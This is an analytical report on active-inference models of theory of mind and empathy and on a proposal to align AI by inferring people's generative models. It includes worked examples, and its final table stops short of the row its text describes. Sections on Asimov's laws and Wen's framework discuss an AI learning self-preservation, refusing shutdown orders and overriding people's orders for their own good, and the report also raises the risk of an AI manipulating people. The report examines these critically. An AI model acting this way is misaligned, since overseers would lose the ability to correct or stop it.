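# Active-inference models of theory of mind and artificial empathy as a way to align AI with people

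## Active inference, theory of mind and empathy

Active inference is a neuroscience theory of how living things perceive and act. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings, updates its beliefs as sensations arrive, and chooses actions that should produce the sensations it prefers or reduce its uncertainty. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues have developed the theory since the mid-2000s. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Hermann von Helmholtz's idea that perception is a kind of unconscious inference.

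The same paper proposes applying the theory to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want. An AI system would treat each person as an active-inference agent, work out which model of the world explains that person's behaviour, and act on the preferences it finds in that model. Judging this proposal requires the mathematics of a single agent and careful definitions of "theory of mind" and "empathy".

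### The generative model

An active-inference agent's internal model is called a generative model because it describes how hidden states of the world generate the agent's observations. In most of the work relevant to alignment, this model is a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, time moves in steps, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the agent sees observations instead of the states.

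Take a person choosing where to have lunch. The office canteen serves a hot meal on 70 percent of days and a cold one on the rest. A new café serves hot meals when its kitchen is working and cold ones when it is not, and the person has no idea whether it is working today. The model has four parts, which the literature labels with letters:

- **A** gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. In the café, a working kitchen means a hot meal for certain. In the canteen the chance is 0.7 whatever is going on in the café's kitchen.
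- **B** gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. Walking to the café changes where the person is and leaves the kitchen as it was.
- **C** holds the prior preferences, a probability distribution over outcomes. This person's puts 0.8 on a hot meal and 0.2 on a cold one.
- **D** holds the initial beliefs. Here they are fifty-fifty on whether the kitchen works.

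C is unusual because it describes the agent's wants as a probability distribution, as if the agent expected to get what it likes. Economists and designers of reinforcement learning (training by reward) use a utility or reward function instead. Either form can easily be converted into the other. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) set the preference for a state proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how strongly the agent is drawn to reward. If β is 1, the lunch preferences mean that the agent values a hot meal about 1.39 (ln 4) units of reward more than a cold one.

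Modellers can define preferences over observations or over states, and they normally fix these preferences in advance. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) found that agents with a sharply defined goal for every step all reached the target corner of a three-by-three grid world from the eighth episode on. But these agents learned less about how moves work in the grid than agents with only a final goal did.

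### Perception and variational free energy

Perception, in this framework, means inferring hidden states from observations. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer: the belief in a state after an observation is proportional to the earlier belief times the probability of that observation in that state. In a model of realistic size the exact calculation takes far too long, because it sums over every possible history. So the agent holds an approximate belief q(s) and improves it by lowering the variational free energy:

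F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s|o) ) − ln p(o)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The second term, −ln p(o), is the surprise, a technical term from information theory for the negative log probability of the observation under the model. Since KL is never negative, F is never lower than the surprise, which is why the literature calls F an upper bound on surprise. The agent can compute F without knowing the exact posterior p(s|o), because F also equals the average of ln q(s) − ln p(o,s) under q, which requires only q and the generative model.

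Suppose the person passes the café and sees a queue, which is 90 percent likely if the kitchen works and 30 percent likely if it does not. The surprise is −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits.) A person who ignored the queue and stayed at fifty-fifty would have a free energy of 0.65 nats. Raising the belief in a working kitchen to 0.75, the value given by Bayes' rule, lowers the free energy to its minimum of 0.51 nats. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* that in larger models the agent usually cannot tell how close its free energy is to the minimum.

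### Planning and expected free energy

Variational free energy concerns observations that the agent already has. To choose a plan (the literature says "policy") the agent needs a score for observations still to come. That score is the expected free energy, G, and lower is better:

G(plan) = KL( q(o|plan) ‖ C(o) ) + E( H( p(o|s) ) )

The first term, risk, is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts under the plan and the outcomes it prefers. The second term, ambiguity, is the uncertainty about observations that would remain for someone who knew the hidden state. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E is an average over what the agent predicts under the plan.

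There is another way to read the same score. Written as a single average over predicted states and observations, G is

G(plan) = E( ln q(o|plan) − ln C(o) − ln p(o|s) )

By Bayes' rule, the ratio q(o|plan) / p(o|s) equals q(s|plan) / q(s|o,plan). Substituting one for the other gives

G(plan) = −E( ln C(o) ) − E( ln q(s|o,plan) − ln q(s|plan) )

The first average measures how well the predicted outcomes satisfy the preferences. The second is the information gain, or epistemic value, which measures how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) gives the full derivation. The equality holds for preferences over observations. Da Costa and colleagues show in their alignment paper that when the preferences are over states, G is only an upper bound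 on the second expression.

For the lunch problem, on a day when the person has not seen the café and still holds fifty-fifty beliefs, the numbers in nats are:

| | Canteen | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.028 | 0.223 |
| Ambiguity | 0.611 | 0 |
| Expected log preference | −0.639 | −0.916 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.693 |
| Expected free energy | 0.639 | 0.223 |

The bottom row is risk plus ambiguity, which equals the negative of the sum of the middle two rows. The canteen offers better odds of a hot meal and has the lower risk, so the person would eat there on preferences alone. The café still gets the better score because eating there would show whether the kitchen works, whereas the person would learn nothing from eating in the canteen.

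Expected free energy counts the information in full even if the person will never visit the café again. In standard decision theory, by contrast, information is valuable for the better choices it allows later. Whether people plan by minimizing expected free energy is an empirical question, so an observer who assumes they do could be wrong.

However, the information term does not always affect the choice. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved that in models with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise of constant variance, every plan gains the same information if actions only shift the state, so the agent just pursues its preferences. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, makes information gain differ between plans again by letting the sensor's noise grow with distance. In the smallest example, staying close yields 0.55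 nats of information and moving away yields 0.17. Whether an active-inference model predicts curiosity therefore depends on how the modeller specifies the link between states and observations.

Researchers also disagree about where expected free energy (G) comes from. Friston's school derives it from assumptions about the physics of systems that persist over time. In the usual algorithm, though, the modeller inserts it as the prior probability of plans, which Torresan and colleagues describe as one of the theory's key moves. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) sets out a version of active inference that doesn't use G. An agent can minimise variational free energy in perception without using G to plan.

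### Precision

The agent does not always take the plan with the lowest score. It chooses each plan with a probability that falls off exponentially:

P(plan) ∝ exp( −γ × G(plan) )

The precision, γ, sets how reliably the agent picks the better-scoring option. At γ = 0, the person in the example is equally likely to choose either lunch. The probability of choosing the café is 60 percent at γ = 1 and 84 percent at γ = 4. Precision acts like the inverse temperature in the choice rules that economists and psychologists already use, but the agent may adjust it from moment to moment as its confidence changes, as in the model in *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference*. Some versions of the choice rule, including the one in *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021), add a term for habit.

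In a standard test case, van Oostrum and colleagues simulate an agent in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm, a loss in the other, and a cue elsewhere that reveals which is which. The agent doesn't know at first which arm holds the reward. It goes to the cue first with a probability of about 30 percent, compared with 27 percent for each arm and 15 percent for staying put. The most probable two-step plan is to go to the cue and remain there, slightly ahead of going to the cue and then to an arm, so the score gives information a lot of weight. But the agent replans at every step. After the cue indicates the right arm, the agent chooses that arm with a probability of 52 percent and the left arm with a probability of 8 percent. Its behavior is sensible on average, but it still errs often because its preferences in this example are mild.

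### Theory of mind

Everything so far concerns one agent and its own model. Theory of mind is the ability to represent another agent's beliefs, goals and plans as distinct from one's own. Suppose a colleague knows that the café's kitchen broke down this morning and sees the person set off for the café. Without theory of mind, the colleague would conclude that the person wants a cold lunch, rather than seeing that the person may want a hot one and not know about the kitchen.

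In active inference, the colleague needs a second generative model, with its own A, B, C and D, to represent the person. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) build such agents in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*. Each agent models its partner using the same structure as its own model and infers the numbers that describe the partner's behaviour. The idea comes from simulation theory, a view in philosophy and psychology that people understand others by running their own mental processes with different settings.

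### The three parts of empathy

Psychologists disagree about how to define empathy, but many separate three components. *Empathy at the Gates*, an article on empathy's role in moral decisions, defines cognitive empathy as working out what another person thinks or feels, which overlaps heavily with theory of mind. It defines affective empathy as feeling the other person's emotion oneself, and empathic concern, which some writers call compassion, as the urge to make the other person better off. When the person comes back from the café with a cold sandwich, a colleague might recognise the disappointment, feel a little of it, or want tomorrow's lunch to go better, and any of these can occur without the others.

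Some evidence supports the separation. *Individual differences in emotion regulation moderate the associations between empathy and affective distress* cites an experiment by Kanske and colleagues that measured shared emotion and the understanding of mental states at the same time, and found the two independent in both behaviour and the brain. Shared feeling also does not reliably lead people to help. *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* notes that taking on someone's distress can also lead people to avoid that person. Many critics of empathy have only this affective component in mind.

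The computational work models inference and concern but leaves out shared feeling. Albarracin and colleagues say this explicitly. Their agents infer what a partner will do, and a single number, the empathy weight λ, sets how much the partner's outcomes count in the agent's choice. The programmer fixes λ, and nothing in the agent corresponds to sharing a partner's emotion. This omission may not matter much for alignment, since people need an AI system to understand what they want and act on it. But the gap between understanding and concern is very important, because a system could infer a person's preferences perfectly and use them against that person.

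### The inverse problem

A generative model and the rule for choosing plans together form a forward model, which gives the probabilities of actions from beliefs and preferences. To infer someone's preferences from their actions, an observer has to run the model backwards using Bayes' rule. The probability of a set of beliefs and preferences, given the actions, is proportional to the probability of the actions given those beliefs and preferences, times the prior probability of those beliefs and preferences. The same software can often do both jobs, and *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* describes a package that simulates behaviour from a model and fits the model to recorded behaviour. Suppose an observer thinks the person at lunch is equally likely to prefer hot meals by 0.8 to 0.2 or cold meals by the same margin, and knows that the person is unsure about the kitchen. With a precision of 1,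 someone who likes hot meals goes to the café with a probability of 60 percent, and someone who likes cold meals with a probability of 73 percent. On seeing the person walk into the café, the observer should lower the probability that they prefer hot meals from 50 percent to 45 percent. A visit to the canteen would have raised it to 59 percent. One choice reveals little here because curiosity draws both kinds of person to the café. These figures also depend on the observer model, which is the observer's assumption about how beliefs and preferences produce behaviour. An observer could draw a different conclusion from the same choice with a Boltzmann-rational model, in which only the value of the options drives choice, or a resource-rational one, in which limits on time and memory also shape it.

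## The proposal: infer a person's model of the world and act on the preferences in it

In the August 2025 revision of *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa and colleagues base their alignment proposal on this inverse problem. They argue that a person's generative model describes both how the person thinks the world works and how the person thinks things should go, so learning the whole model includes learning the person's preferences. Given an observer model, an AI system can infer the person's model from the person's actions. They define being aligned with a person as having high model evidence under that person's model, which means behaving in ways the model makes probable. For example, an assistant is aligned in this sense if it books the restaurant the person had in mind.

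Developers of today's leading assistants instead teach preferences by training a model on judgements about which answers are better. People make these judgements, or other models make them by applying written principles. This training does not require an explicit model of any one person's beliefs.

Da Costa and colleagues recognize that their definition is too weak by itself. A rock, for example, behaves exactly as everyone expects but helps nobody. So they add a measure of well-being and a goal for the AI system to pursue. They call an agent "empathetic" if it has beliefs about another agent's mental state. This is what this report calls theory of mind, and it doesn't imply concern for the other agent. They warn that a competitor could use the same ability to manipulate people.

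### Learning a model unlike one's own

The easiest way to model another mind is to assume "you are like me". An agent that assumes this can use its own generative model for the other agent, and only has to work out what the other has seen and done. Da Costa and colleagues take the idea from earlier work by Karl Friston and Chris Frith. The colleague who knows about the broken kitchen could use this shortcut to conclude that the person heading for the café also likes hot food and hasn't heard the news. This inference is quick, and it is correct if the two are alike. But if the person is going to the café to meet a friend, it is wrong, and the colleague couldn't discover the mistake from their model, which doesn't include meeting a friend as a reason to go.

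An AI system and a person differ much more than two colleagues do. The system doesn't eat, and it may perceive the world through text alone. Da Costa and colleagues say the shortcut fails for an AI teacher, which has to understand how a pupil sees a problem. Such a system would have to learn the structure of the person's model as well as its numbers, including which hidden states the person distinguishes and how they think those states affect one another. For the lunch, it would compare a model containing only the kitchen and the meal with one that also contains the friend. Bayesian model comparison favours the model that best predicts the person's behaviour without unnecessary complexity. Researchers in computational psychiatry already do something similar when they fit several models to a patient's choices and keep the one with the most support.

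But those researchers start with a short list of models that they wrote themselves. A general-purpose AI system would have to search a set of possible models that grows explosively with the number of variables. There are 29,281 ways to connect five variables in a causal graph without loops, and about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to connect ten. Da Costa and colleagues propose two ways to narrow the search. One is to build in "core knowledge" of the kind that infants seem to have. For example, agents can influence each other at a distance but objects cannot, so if two things do, at least one is an agent. The other is to assemble every candidate model from a few standard parts, mostly layers of the decision processes described above, which people can inspect.

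Neither measure guarantees that the right model is among the candidates. Da Costa and colleagues note that a modeller generally doesn't know the process behind the data and so cannot be sure of including it. They expect their class of models to be insufficient for many purposes. They offer a formal argument and a research plan, but the proposal needs agents to be able to represent other agents with different generative models, which they describe as "a capability that remains to be developed".

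### Well-being as log evidence

To help someone, the AI system needs a measure of how that person is doing. Da Costa and colleagues define it as follows:

well-being(t) = log P(d) = −harm(t)

Here d is the data the person has at time t, and P(d) is its probability under the person's own generative model. Harm is therefore the same quantity as surprise, and in practice the system would use variational free energy as a bound on it. If P is the lunch preference distribution, which gives a hot meal a probability of 0.8, then a hot meal does 0.22 nats of harm and a cold one does 1.61.

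The size of these numbers depends on how finely a person divides the world. Suppose a second person also puts 0.8 on hot meals but distinguishes ten hot dishes and likes them equally. Each dish then has a probability of 0.08, and eating any of them counts as 2.53 nats of harm, though this person enjoys lunch just as much as the first. Da Costa and colleagues say that the AI system should choose how fine-grained to make its model of a person by maximizing model evidence. That may produce a good model of each person, but it doesn't make the harm numbers comparable between people.

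They call the definition fairly established in the active-inference literature and cite four works for it, at least three of which complicate it. In *A computational neuroscience perspective on subjective wellbeing within the active inference framework*, Smith, Varshney and colleagues (2022) judge the idea that higher well-being is simply lower variational free energy "likely oversimplified" for human beings, and say that nobody had tested the link. They find a connection with expected free energy more plausible, because someone who keeps failing to reach preferred outcomes will probably feel helpless. Two studies they review found the predicted relation between anxiety and people's confidence in their own plans, but neither measured well-being.

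The experiments on momentary happiness that Smith and colleagues describe give mixed support to the definition of harm as surprise. People are happier in tasks where the odds of a reward are stable, which fits the definition. But a reward also lifts their mood more when it surprises them, which is hard to explain if surprise is harm.

*The Predictive Dynamics of Happiness and Well-Being* (Miller, Rietveld and Kiverstein, 2021) ties good and bad feeling to the change in prediction error over time, so a person whose error is large but falling quickly could feel better than someone whose error is small but rising. *Playfulness and the meaningful life* (Kiverstein and Miller, 2023) argues that uncertainty can help people flourish under the right conditions, because playful people have learned to tolerate and explore it where it is safe. A defender could answer that exploring now leads to better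 predictions later, so well-being is log evidence over a long stretch of life. That answer is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the time span chosen.

### A formal First Law

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Da Costa and colleagues use it as an illustration and don't recommend it as a solution. They imagine an AI system that cares about one variable only, the harm to a target person, and scores its plans by expected free energy:

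G(plan) = KL( P(harm|plan, d) ‖ P(harm|d) ) + E( −log P(o|harm, d) )

In this formula, d is the AI system's own data and o is its future observations. The two terms are still risk and ambiguity, but both now concern only the target person's harm. P(harm|d) is the preferred distribution. The designer sets it to give low harm a high probability, for instance by making the probability fall exponentially as harm rises.

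The formula does not tell the system to make harm as small as possible. It tells the system to match a distribution, and the two can come apart. Suppose that harm is either low or high and that all plans are equally ambiguous. The risk of three plans, in nats, is then:

| Chance of low harm under the plan | Preferred distribution puts 0.9 on low harm | Preferred distribution puts 0.99 on low harm |
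|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| 80 percent | 0.044 | 0.429 |
| 50 percent | 0.511 | 1.614 |

With the milder preference, a plan that leaves a one-in-five chance of high harm scores better than a plan that is certain to prevent it. The sharper preference ranks the plans correctly. A designer could avoid the problem by making the preference very sharp, but the risk term would then outweigh the ambiguity term, and the system would have less reason to find out how the person is.

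Da Costa and colleagues claim that an agent of this kind is naturally curious about other people and cautious around them. Its curiosity, one of the main attractions of the proposal, would lead it to ask about a person's state and plans because the answers reduce ambiguity. An assistant, for example, would ask clarifying questions before starting a task. The agent would be cautious because the risk term heavily penalizes any plan that might lead to outcomes that have very low probability under the preference distribution.

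Both claims follow from the formula only under certain conditions. Curiosity affects a choice only if some plans reveal more than others, and Koudahl and colleagues showed that in one common class of models they don't. The ambiguity term would also favour constantly monitoring the person over asking them questions if monitoring gave clearer readings. What the system is cautious about depends on the preferred distribution and on its estimate of harm, so a system with a wrong model of the person would carefully avoid the wrong things.

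Because the system relies on the person's own model, it plans as far ahead as it estimates the person does. It might then fail to protect someone from an event that they cannot foresee but would certainly mind. When the system looks after several people, Da Costa and colleagues expect it to use the longest of their planning horizons. They suggest giving each person's harm the same preferred distribution and treating the harms as independent, but they leave the ethics of that choice open. One difficulty is that, in the lunch example, the person who distinguishes ten hot dishes would always register more harm than the other, so an AI system with identical targets for both would keep trying to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

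Asimov's Second Law requires robots to obey orders that don't conflict with the First, and the Third requires them to protect themselves unless that conflicts with the first two. Da Costa and colleagues leave both laws for the robot to learn instead of writing formulas for them. The designer puts the other variables back into the calculation with flat preferences, so the robot starts out indifferent to everything except harm, then learns preferences over those variables from experience. Under their definition of harm, disobeying an order harms the person who gave it, so the robot should learn to obey unless obeying would do more harm. It might also learn to preserve itself, since a destroyed robot cannot prevent harm.

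This is a prediction about what a robot would learn, and nobody has built one to test it. The reasoning is also only as safe as the robot's estimate of harm, because a robot that was confidently wrong about what is good for someone would have the same grounds for refusing that person's order to shut down. Da Costa and colleagues accept that their agent might override explicit orders for a person's own good, and they suggest limiting its powers until it understands people well enough.

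### Expecting and wanting

The proposal depends on finding preferences inside a model that also contains predictions, and people often predict things they don't want. Someone who has tried three times to stop drinking may be 90 percent sure of relapsing. If harm is measured against that expectation, a relapse does 0.11 nats of harm, while staying sober does 2.30. An AI system that tried to keep this harm low would help bring about the relapse. By the same measure, a person who expects friends to let them down would be better off with unreliable friends. In a similar case from Smith and colleagues, the belief that one is worthless may sometimes be the belief that best minimizes prediction error.

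Da Costa and colleagues are open to this objection because they write that in active inference "expectations are preferences", so learning a person's world model is enough to know how to align with them. The usual reply is that they mean a special kind of expectation. In the decision processes described earlier, C encodes preferences, while A, B and D encode beliefs about how the world works. If the drinker's C gives staying sober a probability of 0.95, then harm measured against C is 0.05 nats for sobriety and 3.00 nats for a relapse, so relapse now correctly ranks as more harmful.

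Philosophers still debate whether a theory built on prediction can justify this distinction. Followers of David Hume hold that explaining an action takes both a belief and a desire, and that neither reduces to the other. A person whose belief doesn't match the world should change the belief, whereas an unmet desire gives the person a reason to change the world. *Born to Act*, a preprint on desire in active inference, describes the common criticism that the theory accounts for beliefs but leaves out desires. The dark-room problem, a version of the same criticism, is to explain why an agent that minimizes surprise would ever leave a dark, quiet room.

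In *Beyond desire* (2020), the philosopher Andy Clark rejects the complaint. He argues that a single construct can serve as both belief and desire, because some predictions bring about the actions that make them true. *Desire and motivation in predictive processing* assigns this role to a class of "first priors" and adds that feelings help set how much weight each prediction gets.

Colin Klein has raised a problem for views that treat desires as predictions, using the example of a thirsty person who learns that the water is contaminated. To make the person drink in normal conditions, the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must resist contrary evidence. Otherwise the person would stop believing it after an afternoon without water. Yet the news about the water should change the prediction at once. If desires are separate from beliefs, the person can keep their beliefs about thirst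 and stop wanting tap water.

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that the two sides have been discussing different theories. In the older one, agents act because they stubbornly predict good outcomes, and Klein's difficulty applies to it. The newer one began in 2015, when Friston and colleagues introduced expected free energy, and it includes states that work as desires, though it doesn't call them that. Their example is an agent that prefers seeing red but lives in a world where everything is blue. The agent learns to expect blue, and this knowledge goes into A, while its C still favours red. Its beliefs and preferences can therefore change independently.

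This is a good defence of the agent's design, and it answers the objection in the drinker's case as long as C stays separate when the agent learns, which it may not. Junker and colleagues examine a method by Sajid and colleagues in which an agent updates C by Bayes' rule, as it does its other beliefs. The agent comes to prefer whatever it has observed most often, so liking and expecting merge again. Junker and colleagues compare it to a visitor in an Italian village who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti a little more often than anything else, concludes that it must be a favourite, and eats it for life. In the simulations by Sajid and colleagues, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out the obstacles.

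That result bears directly on the Second and Third Laws, which the robot is supposed to acquire by learning preferences as it maximizes model evidence. Da Costa and colleagues cite work by Sajid and colleagues for this step. Junker and colleagues conclude that active inference needs a separate, non-Bayesian way to learn values, like the one reinforcement learning already has. If they are right, the theory keeps the distinction between expecting and wanting but loses the simplicity that made it attractive, because a single process of prediction no longer explains everything.

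The alignment proposal has a similar problem. It defines harm using the evidence for the person's generative model as a whole, without separating out C. In the First Law formula, the predicted and preferred distributions are both written P, and the difference is that one depends on the plan. To use the reply, Da Costa and colleagues would have to measure harm against C alone. The AI system would then have to work out which part of the person's model is C, which behaviour doesn't show directly. If the drinker relapses, an observer could attribute it to a preference for drink, to habit, or to low precision, meaning that the person chose the worse-scoring option by mistake. The theory can represent each of these explanations, but the observer can't tell from that which one is correct.

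A separate C can also change for bad reasons. Smith and colleagues describe a model of people who get used to chronic stress. When no plan brings them closer to what they want, they start to want it less. Their stress falls, but they may stay in an unhealthy relationship as a result. If the drinker stops caring and C flattens to fifty-fifty, a relapse does 0.69 nats of harm instead of 3.00, and an AI system tracking harm would record an improvement. *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being* allows for healthy changes in preferences, since it counts the ability to revise one's own norms as part of health. An AI system acting on inferred preferences would need to tell growth from resignation, which it can't do from log evidence alone.

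### Written preferences and shared equilibria

People could avoid the inference problem by stating their preferences in words. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes a system of many agents, each built on a large language model, that stores the four parts of the generative model as separate pieces of text. For example, A might contain a sentence about what a symmetrical pattern should look like, and C a sentence about preferring simple solutions. Human values are at the outermost layer, and each agent passes preferences down to the agents below it, wording them more firmly the more confident it is. The agents estimate free energy by reasoning in words with two equivalent formulas until the two interpretations agree.

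Writing C and D separately keeps the AI system's expectations apart from its wants, and a person can read both. But the texts contain only what someone thought to write down, whereas Da Costa and colleagues hope to learn preferences that people never state. It's also unclear whether the agents would act on the text. Wen criticizes Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, because the model may learn to produce safe-sounding answers that don't reflect its behaviour. A language model that writes out its own preferences could have the same fault. Wen reports no experiments but proposes testing the design on a set of abstract visual puzzles, and also measuring how the agents respond to correction and how far their preferences drift. Wen also expects such agents to develop forms of self-preservation, much as Da Costa and colleagues do with the Third Law.

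Da Costa and colleagues also consider alignment without theory of mind. The bacteria in a person's gut, for example, are mostly aligned with the person, though they surely have no idea of the person's beliefs. For such cases, they use the concept of a free-energy equilibrium, which Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Free-Energy Equilibria*. Each agent in that framework minimizes a free energy that measures the gap between its beliefs about the future and its preferences, and the agents may be limited reasoners with biased or mistaken models of the world. The concept generalizes the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that engineers could design AI systems to move a whole group, including people, towards such an equilibrium.

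An equilibrium can be stable and still be bad for everyone in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players betray each other at the Nash equilibrium, although both would be better off if neither did. A generalization of Nash equilibrium would have to exclude such outcomes before it could serve as a standard of alignment. Da Costa and colleagues also cite simulations in which populations drift towards a single shared model with shared preferences, possibly over evolutionary time. In a group of people and AI systems, that drift could bring the AI systems' preferences into line with people's, or it could change people's preferences to suit the AI systems.

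## Three models of how people choose, and what each leads an observer to infer

The drinker's relapse fits several explanations, and which one an observer finds most likely depends on the observer's model of how people choose. Most work on the problem uses one of three models. In all three, people are exponentially more likely to choose better options, but the models define "better" differently. The Boltzmann-rational model counts only an option's value. The resource-rational model subtracts a penalty for the effort of thinking, and active inference adds a bonus for information.

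### Noisy maximisation of value

The Boltzmann-rational model takes its name from a formula in physics with the same shape:

P(action) ∝ exp( γ × Q(action) )

Q is the total value the person can expect from taking the action and choosing well afterwards, given the goal under consideration, and γ is the precision. At a precision of 1, an option worth one unit more than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and an option worth five units more is 148 times as likely. Under this model, people mostly make mistakes that lose little value. The mistakes are also random, so nobody regularly prefers the worse of two options.

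In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the exponential rule to whole routes instead of single actions. Inverse reinforcement learning means recovering a reward function from behaviour. They derived the rule by choosing the least committal distribution over routes that matches the average features of the routes people took. Their data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 road features, such as speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 79 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 percent when predicting the fastest route.

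A rival model that applied the exponential rule at each junction scored 77 percent. The gap is small, but the two models can lead to different conclusions about what a driver likes. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first stretch of road. The junction model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, whereas the route model gives each a third. If drivers choose junction by junction, they will take the separate route twice as often as either of the others. An observer using the route model would wrongly conclude that drivers value that route 0.69 (ln 2) units more than the others.

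*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of this family with 360 million parameters, which Google fitted to 110 million trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. This is good evidence that the rule is useful for prediction, but weaker evidence that the fitted rewards are what travellers want, because a model can predict well even if its fitted rewards are wrong.

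The exponential rule has more than one explanation. Economists assume the person always picks the best option, but the observer can't see everything that makes it best. Rawat and Rust show that if the unseen part of each option's value follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the observer will see choices that match the formula above exactly. Another branch of the literature treats the randomness as error. An assistant can't tell the two explanations apart from behaviour alone, but the difference affects whether it should step in. Redirecting a person who takes the longer road helps if they took it by mistake, but is a nuisance if they have a reason the assistant can't see.

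The formula also doesn't specify what the person knows. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the true probabilities. In psychology, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) instead bases its account of how people understand each other on the expectation that agents plan approximately rationally "given their beliefs about the world". An observer using a Boltzmann-rational model can therefore allow for ignorance by computing Q from the person's beliefs instead of from the facts.

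### Limited computation

The resource-rational model starts from the fact that thinking takes time and effort. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who developed the approach in psychology, suppose that a person uses the best available method for reaching a decision once its cost counts too:

best method = the one that maximises E( value of the resulting action ) − cost of the method

A shopper who buys the usual brand of rice without comparing prices may be doing well by this standard, since comparing them could take more effort than the savings are worth.

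To turn the idea into probabilities of actions, an observer needs a definition of the cost. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun measure it by how far a person's choices move away from a default distribution p₀, which describes what the person would do without thinking. The person maximises

E( U ) − (1/γ) × KL( p ‖ p₀ )

where U is the value of each action. The solution is

p(action) ∝ p₀(action) × exp( γ × U(action) )

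If the default is the same for every action, this reduces to the Boltzmann formula, but the precision now measures how easy it is for the person to think. Someone who is tired or hurried therefore stays closer to the default. Rawat and Rust cite a related result by Matějka and McKay in which a person first decides how much to find out about the options, and finding out more takes more effort. The best choices then also follow an exponential rule. Rawat and Rust add that this result covers a single decision, and that for a sequence of decisions the observer would have to track how the person's beliefs develop.

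Another version gives the person an inference budget, meaning a number of steps k that they can think ahead. The observer doesn't know the budget and averages over it:

P(action | goal) = Σ P(k) × P(action | goal, k)

An observer that assumes people are Boltzmann-rational with high precision would take a chess player who overlooks a checkmate four moves away for someone who doesn't much want to win. An observer that allows for a limited planning budget can conclude that the player wants to win but looked only two moves ahead. Unlike Boltzmann noise, errors from limited planning systematically favour defaults and quick rewards.

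The main objection to resource-rational models is that almost any behaviour is optimal under some assumption about how much effort thinking takes. The models are informative only when something besides the choice itself constrains that assumption, such as how long the person took to decide or how much they had to keep in mind.

### Correct updating in a possibly wrong model

An observer that assumes active inference uses the rule from the lunch example. With expected free energy written out as preferences and information, it is

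P(plan) ∝ exp( γ × ( E( ln C(o) ) + information gain ) )

In this account, a person's model of the world may have the wrong probabilities in A or B, or may leave out a variable that matters. But it assumes that the person updates their beliefs within that model by Bayes' rule, or by the closest approximation they can compute, and values information for its own sake.

In the version that Torresan and colleagues use, the score rewards "novelty", the expected gain in knowledge about the entries of A and B, as well as information about the current state of the world. Someone who has just moved to a town might try a side street to learn where it leads, even if they have no use for it that day. This version also makes a plan less probable if it fits badly with what the person has observed so far.

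Apart from the information term, the rule is the Boltzmann rule with ln C as the reward. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, show that expected free energy behaves like a negative value function in reinforcement learning, with information gain as part of the reward at each step. They used this connection to learn prior preferences from expert demonstrations, and their method did about as well as conventional inverse reinforcement learning. So an active-inference observer doesn't need new methods to infer preferences from behaviour. The main difference from the Boltzmann model is what the reward contains.

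The Boltzmann model uses one number for both how much a person cares about the outcome and how reliably they choose. Active inference uses separate numbers, because the sharpness of C multiplies only the preferences, while γ multiplies both the preferences and the information gain.

### A detour to the notice board

A person wants coffee, and one of two cafés is open today. Before going to either, the person makes a two-step detour to a notice board that lists the open one. Going to the wrong café first would have added six steps. The observer considers it possible that the person wants coffee (prior probability 0.9) or likes looking at the board (0.1). Precision is 2 per step. For someone who likes the board, looking at it is worth two steps more than the detour takes, so they make the detour with a probability of 0.982.

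Suppose the observer assumes that the person already knows which café is open. For a coffee drinker, the detour then wastes two steps, and its probability is 1/(1 + e⁴), or 0.018. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person likes the board is

0.1 × 0.982 / ( 0.1 × 0.982 + 0.9 × 0.018 ) ≈ 0.86

If the observer allows for the person's ignorance, the detour saves one step overall, because a guess is wrong half the time and guessing therefore uses three steps on average. A coffee drinker should take the detour with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.881. For the active-inference observer, the board also provides ln 2 (0.69) nats of information. The last row of the table adds this to the exponent, with γ at 1 and a penalty of 2 nats per step under C.

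| What the observer assumes about a coffee drinker | Probability of the detour | Resulting probability of "likes the board" |
|---|---|---|
| Knows which café is open | 0.018 | 86 percent |
| Doesn't know, and will use what the board says | 0.881 | 11 percent |
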